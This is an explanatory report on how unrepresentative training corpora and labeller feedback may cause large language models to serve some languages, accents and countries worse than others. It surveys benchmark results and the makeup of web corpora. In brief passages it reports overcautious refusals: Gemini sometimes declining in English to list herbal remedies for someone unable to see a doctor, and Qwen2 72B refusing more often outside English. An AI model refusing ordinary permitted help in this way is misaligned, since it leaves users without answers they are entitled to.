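# Unrepresentative training data and human feedback as a cause of unequal AI performance

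## What does it mean for training data and human feedback to be representative?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from a very large body of existing text and a much smaller body of examples and judgments that show which answers people consider good. Neither comes evenly from the people who use the models. Some languages have far more text online than others, and the people who judge answers for a developer differ in many ways from the models' users. Researchers call such material unrepresentative and have proposed it as one cause of a well-documented pattern in which the same model often gives better answers to some groups than to others.

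In 2025, for example, translators who work with refugees compared three models' answers to asylum seekers' questions in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. One prompt described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss in a person who could not see a doctor because they lacked immigration papers. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, Google's Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies in English, and instead called the symptoms serious and advised professional care. It gave the list every time in Pashto, Arabic and Kurdish.

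The symptoms are as serious in Pashto as in English, so the Pashto answer is worse, but it is much harder to tell why. Gemini may have learned from too little Pashto writing about medicine, or its developers may have taught it caution mostly with English examples, or both. These possible causes arise at different stages of training, and different people contribute to each stage.

### Whose text and whose judgment enter at each stage

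Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a pretraining corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books, forum posts and computer code, and the model's internal numbers are adjusted until it predicts well how passages in the corpus continue. The people represented at this stage are the writers of these texts, most of whom wrote for other readers, with no thought of a language model. The developer's judgment also shapes the corpus, through filters that keep some pages and throw out others. If one community has written a thousand times as much of the corpus as another, the model gets roughly a thousand times as much practice on the first community's language and concerns.

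A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. It also tends to reproduce whatever its corpus contains, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Developers therefore train it further, and all of this later training is called post-training.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs example prompts with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. The examples come from contractors, the developer's own staff, or another language model whose output the developer has accepted. These sources are few compared with the writers of the corpus, but they strongly influence the length, caution and tone of the model's answers.

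Then comes preference training, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne breaks it into four steps:

1. Labellers, whom many papers call annotators, rank several possible answers to a prompt by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several labellers have ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
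4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

In the usual design, the reward model gives each answer to a prompt a number *r*, and the developer fits these numbers so that they predict the labellers' choices:

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73 percent of the time. The formula includes the prompt and the answers but not the person choosing, so a reward model of this kind treats all the labellers as one person with somewhat noisy tastes.

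The reinforcement learning step doesn't require new human judgments. The language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to favor answers like those that scored well. The choice of prompts still matters, because if none are in Pashto, the model isn't trained directly on answering in Pashto in this step, and any improvement there has to carry over from other languages.

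Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the labellers' comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), so the labellers' judgments still influence the model. Others replace the labellers with an AI judge, a language model that rates the answers. Human preferences then influence the model indirectly, through whatever shaped the judge.

The developer's staff also influence each of these steps. They recruit the labellers, write their instructions and decide how to count their votes. Some developers test labellers against answers that staff have marked as correct. If they then drop labellers who disagree with those answers too often, the staff's views shape the result even though outsiders did the labelling.

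The later stages also draw on fewer languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that safety training is rarely done outside English, and then only in a handful of languages with plenty of digital text. That would fit the Gemini case, in which the model could evidently write Pashto but did not show the caution it sometimes showed in English. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because outsiders cannot inspect what went into Gemini's training.

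### Three senses of "representative"

Calling a corpus or a pool of labellers unrepresentative implies that some other one would be representative, but people mean quite different things by the word. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace its use through more than a century of statistics and a longer period of politics, and advise writers to use it sparingly. Three of its senses matter for language models: proportional match, coverage and authority.

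In the sense of **proportional match**, a corpus is representative if it is a miniature of the population, with each language, region or age group making up the same share of both. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count, which some of his colleagues thought dangerous. Kiaer tried two methods of selection. In one, he followed an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of a surname, so that nobody's preferences could influence the choice. In the other, he used census figures to decide how many people to question in each county, and told his surveyors to visit the well-off and the poor as well as the middle class.

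Whether a corpus is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent, which someone has to specify. A corpus that mirrors everyone alive would look very different from one that mirrors everyone who uses a particular chatbot. Even once the population is specified, no corpus can match it in every respect. Kiaer compared his sample to a small barrel whose contents resemble those of a large one, whichever way one probes them. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal impossible, because there are too many characteristics to check and they would also have to match in combination. For example, a corpus could have the right share of Spanish and the right share of writing by people over seventy, but almost no Spanish by people over seventy.

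**Coverage** means having enough material about each relevant group. The statistician Jerzy Neyman laid the groundwork for this idea in 1934, when he argued that a *method* of sampling could be representative even if "representative sample" was hard to define. He helped establish stratified sampling, in which the surveyor divides the population into groups and samples at random from each. In the theory that grew from this work, people can have different chances of selection, as long as the surveyor knows those chances and weights the answers accordingly. Oversampling a small group is then good practice, because it yields enough cases to learn something about that group. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji brought a similar idea to machine learning with the term "user-representative", which they use for datasets that represent every subgroup of users equally, whatever the subgroup's size.

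**Authority** is the political sense, in which a representative speaks or decides for others. In a 1967 book that Chasalow and Levy draw on, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin treated likeness as only one account of what makes someone a representative. Other accounts rest on expertise, or on whether people chose the representative and can hold them responsible.

People can resemble a group without having any authority to speak for it, and they can also speak for a group without being typical of it. American crop statistics show both. In 1862 a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to pick a man of good judgment to report on the local harvest, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours because they were better at judging crops. Their reports proved inaccurate, and in the 1920s farmers began to report only on their own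 farms. The reporting farmers now needed to be like the rest, so the department eventually turned to random sampling. The sampled farmers resembled other farmers but had no say over what happened to the numbers. Random selection also ended the department's long relationship with its volunteers, and the figures came to serve government planners more than farmers.

Calling a sample "representative" can also give it undeserved authority. George Gallup presented his opinion polls of the 1930s and 1940s as a voice for the common man. The historian Sarah Igo, whom Chasalow and Levy cite, found that the early polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes.

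According to Coyne, labellers have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A contractor who ranks answers alone, following company instructions, meets neither condition. Whether labellers should be representative of the public at all is disputed.

A hypothetical corpus shows how these senses of "representative" can conflict. Icelandic has something like 400,000 speakers, or about one in 20,000 of the world's eight billion people. If a developer assembled a trillion words and divided them among languages in proportion to their speakers, Icelandic would get 50 million words, about as many as 500 long novels. The model would have to learn Icelandic grammar, slang, medicine and tax law from those words, and it would handle Icelandic badly unless a great deal carried over from other languages (cross-lingual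 transfer). Including ten times as much Icelandic would improve coverage, but the corpus would no longer match the world's population. In either version, the writers would have no authority to speak for other Icelanders. People who posted recipes in Reykjavik never agreed to do that, and nobody asked them how a chatbot should behave.

The amount of text in each language in real corpora is not proportional to its number of speakers. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, stress that a language's speakers and its digital resources are separate quantities, because some widely spoken languages have little good text and some small ones have a fair amount. A language is "low-resource" if it is short of text or labelled data, even if a hundred million people speak it.

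### Quality gaps and preference gaps

"Worse for some groups" is ambiguous too. A **quality gap** is a difference in how correct or useful a model is for two groups, judged by a standard that both accept. For example, English and Spanish speakers in Ohio vote under the same law, so answers to their questions about voting rules can be judged by the same standard. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) compared six current models' replies to voters' questions with full answers they had written from official sources. When asked whether one can vote by mail in a given state, the models left out necessary details more often in Spanish than in English. The models could search the web, so the difference may come partly from how they searched rather than from what they had learned. It is a quality gap whatever its cause. The definition excludes cases where people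 cannot reach or afford a model, which is a problem of access.

da Silva and Eicher measure the gap in reading comprehension between English and another language by keeping the model, the question and the correct answer the same, changing only the language of the passage, and subtracting the score in that language from the score in English. The model always replies in English, so the result reflects how well it reads Swahili, for example, but not how well it writes it, and a Swahili speaker using a chatbot depends on both. *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical test questions in nine languages, was created partly because a low score on a translated test may reflect a weak model, a bad translation or both. Physicians and other medical experts therefore checked every translated question.

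A **preference gap** is a difference in how well a model's behaviour matches what two groups want, when they want different things. Suppose many people ask a chatbot for a joke about a saint. Most members of one group want to hear the joke, and most of another want the chatbot to decline politely. No official source settles which reply is correct. A model that always tells the joke suits the first group and offends the second.

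A researcher can establish a quality gap with an answer key and a few competent markers, but establishing a preference gap requires asking people from each group what they want. Disagreement among labellers also means different things in the two cases. Coyne observes that when labellers judge a matter of fact, agreement suggests that they are converging on the truth, and a majority vote can be a reasonable way to cancel out mistakes. When labellers represent a community's preferences, their disagreement is part of what the developer needs to know, and a majority vote discards it.

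The remedies differ as well. A developer can in principle close a quality gap without making the model worse for anyone else. Adding the missing deadline to the Spanish answer, for example, does not harm English-speaking voters, and more Spanish text or better examples in Spanish might be enough to fix it. When two groups want different jokes, more data will not resolve the disagreement, so the developer has to side with one group, find some compromise, or let the model behave differently for different people.

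Many real answers involve both gaps. It is a medical fact that chest pain with night sweats and weight loss needs a doctor, and an answer that leaves this out is worse for anyone. But sensible people could disagree about whether the chatbot should also refuse to name any herbal remedy to someone who has just explained that they cannot see a doctor.

### Visible and hidden groups

A model can treat two groups differently only if its input differs between them. The language of a prompt is always visible, and dialect often is, though many people who speak a dialect switch to the standard form when they type. When groups are visible, a model can work well for one and badly for another without anyone intending it, and a researcher can look for the difference by translating or rewording the same prompt. However, this test compares only prompts, and some people can switch languages or dialects more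 easily than others. Bilingual voters who get an answer with little detail in Spanish can ask again in English, an option that voters who speak only Spanish don't have.

A user's age, politics and religion are usually hidden from the model. If a Catholic and an atheist type the same words into a new chat, the model cannot distinguish them, so any difference in how well it serves them must come from what they want from the answer. Groups defined by these hidden traits therefore mostly face preference gaps. They can also face quality gaps when they ask about different things or phrase their questions differently, as older people may.

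A user trait that is hidden from a model in one chat may be visible in another. Chatbots increasingly keep notes on their users, and de la Fuente and colleagues point out that these stored profiles and earlier chats shape the answers real people get, an effect that tests with blank accounts miss. Models also infer traits that users haven't stated. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a guardrail, a model that checks another model's answers, which assumed a user was Syrian although the prompt mentioned no nationality.

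Country is an awkward case because a model may infer it from the user's language. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes the risk this poses to people whose preferred language does not match the country they live in. Someone in Texas who asks in Spanish about sick pay might get a fluent and accurate account of the rules in Spain, and would have to know a fair amount about American employment law to notice the error.

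## How unequal are current models across languages, groups and regions?

Researchers have measured quality gaps between languages much more thoroughly than gaps between accents, social groups or countries. Language is the easiest to study because researchers can translate a test and give it to the same model again. In the 2026 tests, models still do far worse in many small languages than in English, although the gap in translation has narrowed. Gaps of every kind vary too much between models for a single figure to describe them.

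### Translation

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages, from German and Chinese to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. The models came from 13 developers and were released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated English sentences into another language and then, in a fresh request, translated its own version back into English. Three AI judges scored how much of the original meaning survived. In one common failure, a sentence about a woman dismissing a man's concerns came back without any mention of who dismissed them.

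This method, called round-trip translation, lets the AI judges compare English with English, which matters because they are unreliable in the languages where models are weakest. To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips. Their average scores correlated with the judges' averages about equally well for high-resource languages (0.80) and low-resource languages (0.78). The judges were slightly stricter than the linguists about high-resource languages and equally strict about low-resource ones, so their scores may slightly understate the gap between the two groups.

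On the harder half of the sentences, the average score across all the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.88 for German. It was 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores mostly follow a language's share of the text on the web, with exceptions such as Maltese, which scored about 0.74 despite having very little text on the web. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which may have given the models many professional translations to learn from.

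Newer models do better in low-resource languages. Over the period the test covers, the average score for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages.

Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a score of 0.82 has little room to rise. But the low-resource languages also closed a larger share of their remaining distance to a perfect score, about 27 percent compared with about 17 percent for the high-resource languages, although rounding makes the second figure uncertain by several points. The trend compares different models and does not follow any single model over time. Few of the models date from before 2025, so the starting point is the least certain part of the trend.

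All three authors work for TrainAI, a part of the translation company RWS that sells data to AI developers. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that models need better data in small languages, though other findings would help sales more than the rapid progress they report. They also keep the test sentences private, so developers are less likely to train on them, but outsiders cannot rerun the test. The sentences could still end up in training data, because testing a model involves sending them to the company that runs it, and not every company promises not to train on them.

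Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found similar results with a harsher version of the method. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, they had models translate 200 texts from English through chains of four languages and back. One chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. A text passed if an AI judge gave the final English version at least 80 on a standard scale of translation errors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97 percent of the time on chains of high-resource languages and 59 percent on the two chains that included low-resource ones. The next best model on those two chains, Google's Gemma 4 31B, fell from 89 to 32 percent. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B fell from 68 percent to almost zero.

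Errors accumulate along a chain, so these pass rates overstate the loss in any one language. If each of the five translation steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, about 59 percent of texts would pass all five. The chains also can't be used to identify which language the errors came from, whereas the single round trips in *M-GATE* can.

### Reading, medicine and web tasks

To translate, a model has to both understand a language and write it. Da Silva and Eicher tested understanding alone by changing only the language of the passage. They asked five recent models questions about 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, and scored each answer by its word overlap with an English reference answer. The average score was 0.456 when the models read the articles in English, and 0.078 (about 17 percent) lower across the 16 other languages.

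Portuguese scored 0.061 below English, even though it is a high-resource language. The other 16 languages scored only about 0.016 below Portuguese on average, so most of the measured gap is between English and other languages in general.

Some of this English advantage may come from the scoring. A model that has read the English article can repeat its wording, while a model that has read the Portuguese version may give a correct answer in different words and lose marks. The results by question type fit this explanation. Among questions scored by word overlap, the gap was largest for those about facts stated outright in the article, where copying helps most, and smallest for those about the article's purpose.

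People also rated the answers, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.154 for every quality they rated, so these ratings are weak evidence. When raters compared two answers side by side, they preferred the one based on the higher-resource language in 61.6 percent of 138 clear decisions, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This supports the direction of the gap but is little help in estimating its size.

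Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the language. The models did slightly better with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones, and much worse with articles in Ayacucho Quechua, Aymara and Fon, a language of Benin. In a side test of only 36 questions, an English article raised scores by 0.147 compared with no article, but the same article in Fon raised them by just 0.006.

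All the articles come from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators cover an unusual number of small languages. The study therefore has better translations than most, but they cover only a narrow kind of text. When da Silva and Eicher repeated the test with three of the models on a general-purpose collection of texts, the gap was 0.136. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the languages ranked in much the same order.

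Models' accuracy on medical questions can differ widely among languages that researchers class together. *HealMed* reports results for 14 models on medical questions with fixed answers. Compared with English, average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 lower in Zulu. The study classes Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages, but the models did no worse in Thai than in Japanese. When ten of the models wrote out their answers in full, an AI judge found problems with medical terminology in half of the Swahili answers and 64 percent of the Zulu ones.

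Models increasingly act on a user's behalf, and how well they do this also varies by language. Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six working websites for *LOWAGENT*, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government services portal. Each site has English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic versions, which share the same code and use equivalent data. In one shopping task with a price limit, an agent working in English applied the price filter and chose a suitable product. The agent working in Bengali found the right kind of product but skipped the filter and chose one that broke the limit.

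For six of the models, the table gives the share of 450 text-based tasks completed in English and the change in percentage points for each other language.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
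| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the table, lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna in three of the four languages. Newer models therefore don't always perform more evenly across languages, despite the general trend in translation. However, the researchers ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, in which it does little or no reasoning before it acts. In the tests by Burkert and colleagues, turning reasoning on improved translation in all 27 comparisons, so GPT-6 Luna might lose less at a higher setting. The smallest differences in the table also mean little, since Gemini's loss of 1.5 points in Hindi amounts to about seven tasks.

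### Closed and open models

Closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, generally performed more evenly across languages than open models, whose weights anyone can download. The five closed models in *HealMed* had the five smallest gaps between higher-resource and lower-resource languages, from 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points. They answered 79 to 84 percent of questions correctly in the lower-resource languages, and no other model got above 60 percent. Three models specialised for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not make up for weakness in the lower-resource languages.

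Openness itself is probably not the reason, because the open models in these tests tend to be smaller or older than the closed ones. *HealMed*, for instance, compares closed models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8, with open ones from 2024, such as DeepSeek-V3. Open models also differ greatly among themselves. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B were both about 65 percent accurate overall in *HealMed*, but their gaps were 9.7 and 26.8 points, respectively. In the translation chains of Skorobogat and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B did better on low-resource languages than a Qwen model with more than ten times as many parameters. These differences suggest that a developer's choices about languages matter at least as much as size, although outsiders can rarely see those choices.

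A model that is strong in English can also have a large gap. Of the five models that da Silva and Eicher tested, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English and the largest gap, at 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest gap, at 0.062.

None of these tests includes the flagship models that developers released in autumn 2026. The closest models tested are small or mid-sized ones, such as GPT-6 Luna, and flagships from the first half of the year. Scores in low-resource languages have risen quickly, so the newest flagships may well score higher than any model reported here, but they may still have gaps.

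### How the tests distort comparisons

Most multilingual tests are translated from English, and the translation can change the result. *HealMed* measured this effect by running the same questions before and after medical experts corrected the machine translations. The corrections raised or lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. For the best closed models, these changes are about as large as the whole gap between languages. A researcher who relied on machine translation could easily report a gap of that size where none exists, or miss a real one.

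For written answers, the AI judge gave lower scores on the corrected questions than on the machine-translated ones in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The researchers suspect that the judge favours answers that follow the literal wording of a machine translation. If so, machine-translated tests scored by an AI judge would overstate models' performance in ways that native speakers would notice.

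Test results depend on where the questions come from as well as on how well they are translated. *CulturALL* (2026) uses tasks based on the everyday life of speakers of 14 languages. Translating the prompts into English lowered accuracy by 8.08 percent, even though models usually do best in English. Translation seems to have removed cultural detail that the models needed. A test first written in English similarly favors English over the languages it is translated into.

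Round-trip translation avoids bad reference translations, but it still begins and ends in English. One of the sample sentences that Burkert and colleagues published calls a man more of a Walter Mitty than a Casanova. A model has to translate both allusions into Fijian and back, but no sentence tests whether a Fijian allusion can be translated into English. The researchers acknowledge that a low score reflects both the model's weakness and the difficulty of expressing the same thing in a distant language, and that they can't separate the two. Anyone trying to establish how much of the loss comes from training data needs that distinction, although the loss to a user who needs the translation is the same either way.

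Some multilingual tests barely measure language ability. Developers often report scores on mathematics or general knowledge questions in many languages as evidence of multilingual ability. Skorobogat and colleagues found that six models' scores on a translated mathematics competition had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their scores on a similar competition in English, but almost no correlation with users' ratings of the models in other languages. When one of the models got a translated problem wrong, the error was usually in the mathematics, not in its comprehension of the question. A developer can therefore raise a "multilingual" score by making a model better at mathematics, without improving its Thai. Scores for round-trip translation tracked users' ratings closely, also with a correlation of 0.94, but that comparison covered only the same six models and seven widely spoken languages,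 so it can't confirm that the method works as well for Hausa.

Even a test written from scratch in each language can mislead if its difficulty differs between languages. Burkert and colleagues asked professional linguists in each language to write sentences that would trick models into misjudging the grammar, and kept the hardest. More than half of the 53 models did no better than guessing on these sentences. Models that failed on them did well on ordinary errors. Burkert and colleagues warn against using the grammar scores to rank languages, because a low score in Khmer may only mean that the linguists writing in Khmer were especially good at tricking models.

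A gap measured in percentage points can make a weak model look fair, because its score in English is already low. In the website tests by Monjur and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 16.6 percentage points lower in Amharic than in English, while that of the very small model Gemma 3 4B was only 6.7 points lower. But Gemma 3 4B completed only 12.7 percent of the tasks in English, so it lost more than half of its successes in Amharic, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5.6 Luna.

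Finally, test designers decide which languages to include and which to call low-resource. Monjur and colleagues call Hindi low-resource, but Skorobogat and colleagues class a chain of languages that includes it as medium-resource, so averages for "low-resource languages" from different studies are not directly comparable. *M-GATE*, the broadest survey available, leaves out Kurdish because the language has two competing written standards and no single authority on grammar. This excludes Sorani Kurdish, one of the languages in the refugee translators' tests. People whose language lacks an agreed standard may be among those AI serves worst, and its performance in their language is also among the hardest to measure.

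### Accents and non-native English

There is less evidence about differences between groups that share a language. The multilingual tests described so far include no information about users except their language. Researchers can't use translation to reproduce how an older person or a recent immigrant would ask a question, so they have to collect speech or writing from members of each group or simulate it.

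Speech recognition is the best-studied case, because mistakes in a transcript are easy to count. These mistakes affect anyone who talks to a chatbot that first turns speech into text, since the model responds to the transcript. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognition systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English in different accents. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The difference, averaged over the systems, ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Because the study chose the worst-handled accent in each set,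 these figures show how badly recognition can fail for a group rather than how much worse it is for a typical accent.

Speech recognition made much less progress than translation, with the difference shrinking by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. Recognition of standard American English stayed good, but the error rate for some minority accents rose by as much as 65 points between generations of systems. The authors think that developers miss such failures because they seldom look for them. Developers reported 61 evaluations of these systems, and only 12 took any account of a range of accents.

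Speech recognition accuracy also differs between ethnic groups within one region. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average word error rate was 15 percent for white speakers, 20 percent for African Americans, 21 percent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 percent for Mexican Americans. The choice of service mattered more than the speaker's group. Amazon's error rate for its worst-served group was 13 percent, lower than any of the other three companies' rates for white speakers. IBM's service made as many errors for white speakers as for African Americans, but far more for Mexican Americans.

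For text, the most detailed recent evidence concerns people who write to a chatbot in English as a second language. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a language model to translate real prompts by Chinese-speaking users from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. The study varied five features separately, including organisation, vocabulary and spelling, and collected answers from 34 open models. When a prompt was poorly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same weakness, but the models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes.

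An AI judge also rated the quality of the answers on a five-point scale. Improving one feature of the prompt by one point on a four-point scale raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. If each step has the same effect, improving a feature from worst to best would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. That is a modest difference in a single answer, but it disadvantages people who may be using the chatbot because they find it hard to write in English.

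The experiment has several weaknesses. A model imitated the non-native writing, always starting from Chinese, but real learners' mistakes vary with their first language. The AI judge's ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two people. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first answer, and a user may get a better one by asking again, though that takes longer. One of the five features is how fully the prompt develops its ideas, and a vaguer request may deserve a vaguer answer, so some of the measured effect may not be unfair treatment.

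There is even less evidence on age, religion and social class. Older studies found that speech recognition worked worse for children, elderly people and people from poorer backgrounds. No one has tested the quality of written answers across these groups on a scale comparable to the tests of 30 languages.

### Knowledge of different countries

A model can be fluent in someone's language and still do poorly on questions about where they live. Several studies find that models are more accurate about richer or Western places. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Models of every family and size did best on questions about the Americas and Europe, and worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Since 78 percent of the questions concern North America, a model could get most of the questions about Africa wrong with little effect on its total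 score.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) also reports that models predicted these perceptions more accurately in countries with higher incomes and more internet users. National income accounted for 11 to 27 percent of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model. One possible explanation is that poorer countries are scarce in the training data. Another is that surveys in those countries are less precise, which would make any prediction look worse.

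Other results are less clear. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, neither region nor language made a dramatic difference. Eight of nine models were more accurate about high-income regions than low-income ones, by at most 5.8 percentage points. When the models could look facts up in a database, four were more accurate about high-income regions and five about low-income ones. For the five models tested in all 17 languages, scores on the same questions differed by at most 5.7 points between languages.

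*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested models on questions that combine times and places and found no clear pattern by income or continent. Contrary to its authors' expectations, Meta's Llama 3 70B did best on African countries. One possible reason is that most African countries don't change their clocks in summer, which makes the time there easier to work out. If so, the result reflects the questions more than the model's training data.

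Studies that vary both the country and the language show that the effects of the two can differ. *TiEBe* (2025) tests models' knowledge of notable events from around the world. For most regions, it made little difference whether the question was in English or the local language, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, which is spoken in Papua New Guinea. One model, Qwen2 72B, also did much worse outside English, mainly because it refused to answer more often. Counting refusals as errors would make this look like missing knowledge.

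*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models sometimes answered questions about India, China and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, so the gap isn't simply between Western and non-Western countries. But the models answered best in Western languages, even on questions about non-Western countries. Someone who asks about India in Hindi may therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question in English, although the model has evidently learned the facts.

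## Whose text reaches the training corpus, and whose is lost?

Models tend to translate best into languages with a large share of the web's text, and web pages make up a large part of most pretraining corpora. These pages usually come from Common Crawl, a long-running project that copies public web pages and distributes the copies for free. Some groups write few of these pages. Developers then discard most of what they collect, including more of some people's writing than of others'.

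### Web pages per speaker

Burkert and colleagues list each language's share of the pages in an early 2026 Common Crawl collection beside its number of first- and second-language speakers. English has 41 percent of the pages. Finnish has 0.37 percent and 5.5 million speakers, while Arabic has 0.65 percent and 370 million speakers. Finnish therefore has about 38 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic (0.067 versus 0.0018 percentage points per million speakers). The last column of the table gives the share per million speakers for other languages.

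| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (Arabic = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 58 |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | 38 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 25 |
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% | up to 16 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99% | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 1 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.33 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.07 |

These figures count pages, which vary in length, and the software behind them probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts. Those missed pages could exaggerate the gap between Finnish and Arabic, but the software would have to miss about 97 percent of Arabic pages to account for the whole gap.

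However, the amount of practice a model gets in a language depends on the total amount of text, and Arabic has nearly twice as many pages as Finnish. The per-speaker figure shows how far the web is from representing the world's population proportionally. It is less informative about coverage, although Arabic pages have to cover the laws and local affairs of some twenty countries, and Finnish pages mainly those of one.

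Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but fewer than 1/500 as many web pages per speaker as Finnish. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English on the Philippine web. Many people who speak Tagalog at home evidently write online in English, so their pages add to the English total. The number of speakers limits how many people could write in a language, but schools, employers and readers influence which language those people use.

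English text also comes disproportionately from a few countries. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers hosting 175,000 pages from C4, an English corpus made from a 2019 web crawl. Just over half the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 percent, Pakistan 0.06 percent and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent space in foreign data centres, so these figures understate how much people in those countries write, perhaps by a lot.

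### Collection and language identification

If someone in Lagos posts a recipe on a blog in Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language that tens of millions of people speak, Common Crawl may miss it, because it finds pages by following links and few other sites may link to the blog. It also skips pages that a site's owner has closed to crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Conversations and private messages never become public pages, so the crawler can't collect them. Losses at this stage are hard to measure because researchers have no list of the pages the crawler missed.

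If the crawler does find the recipe, a program called a language identifier has to work out its language. An identifier can only choose among the languages it covers, so it may label text in any other language as one of these, and the developer may then discard the text. Text in languages that resemble English may also be lost. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) used an identifier to remove stray English lines from its data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin because the identifier mislabeled too much of it as English.

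Their main experiment tested how well language identifiers work on ordinary web text. More than eighty volunteers marked the language of lines from web pages, producing 373,230 labeled lines in 109 languages. The researchers then scored eight widely used identifiers from 0 to 100, deducting points both for missing text in a language and for wrongly assigning other text to it. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on the web lines. The two averages cover different sets of languages, so the size of the drop is approximate. No identifier averaged above 79.3 on the web lines, even when the researchers counted only the languages it supports.

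One reason is that religious text is often the only material available for training a language identifier on a small language, so the identifier recognises scripture well but struggles with other text, such as recipes. The test may understate the problem, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find most of the lines that the volunteers checked. Pages that those identifiers missed had little chance of entering the test.

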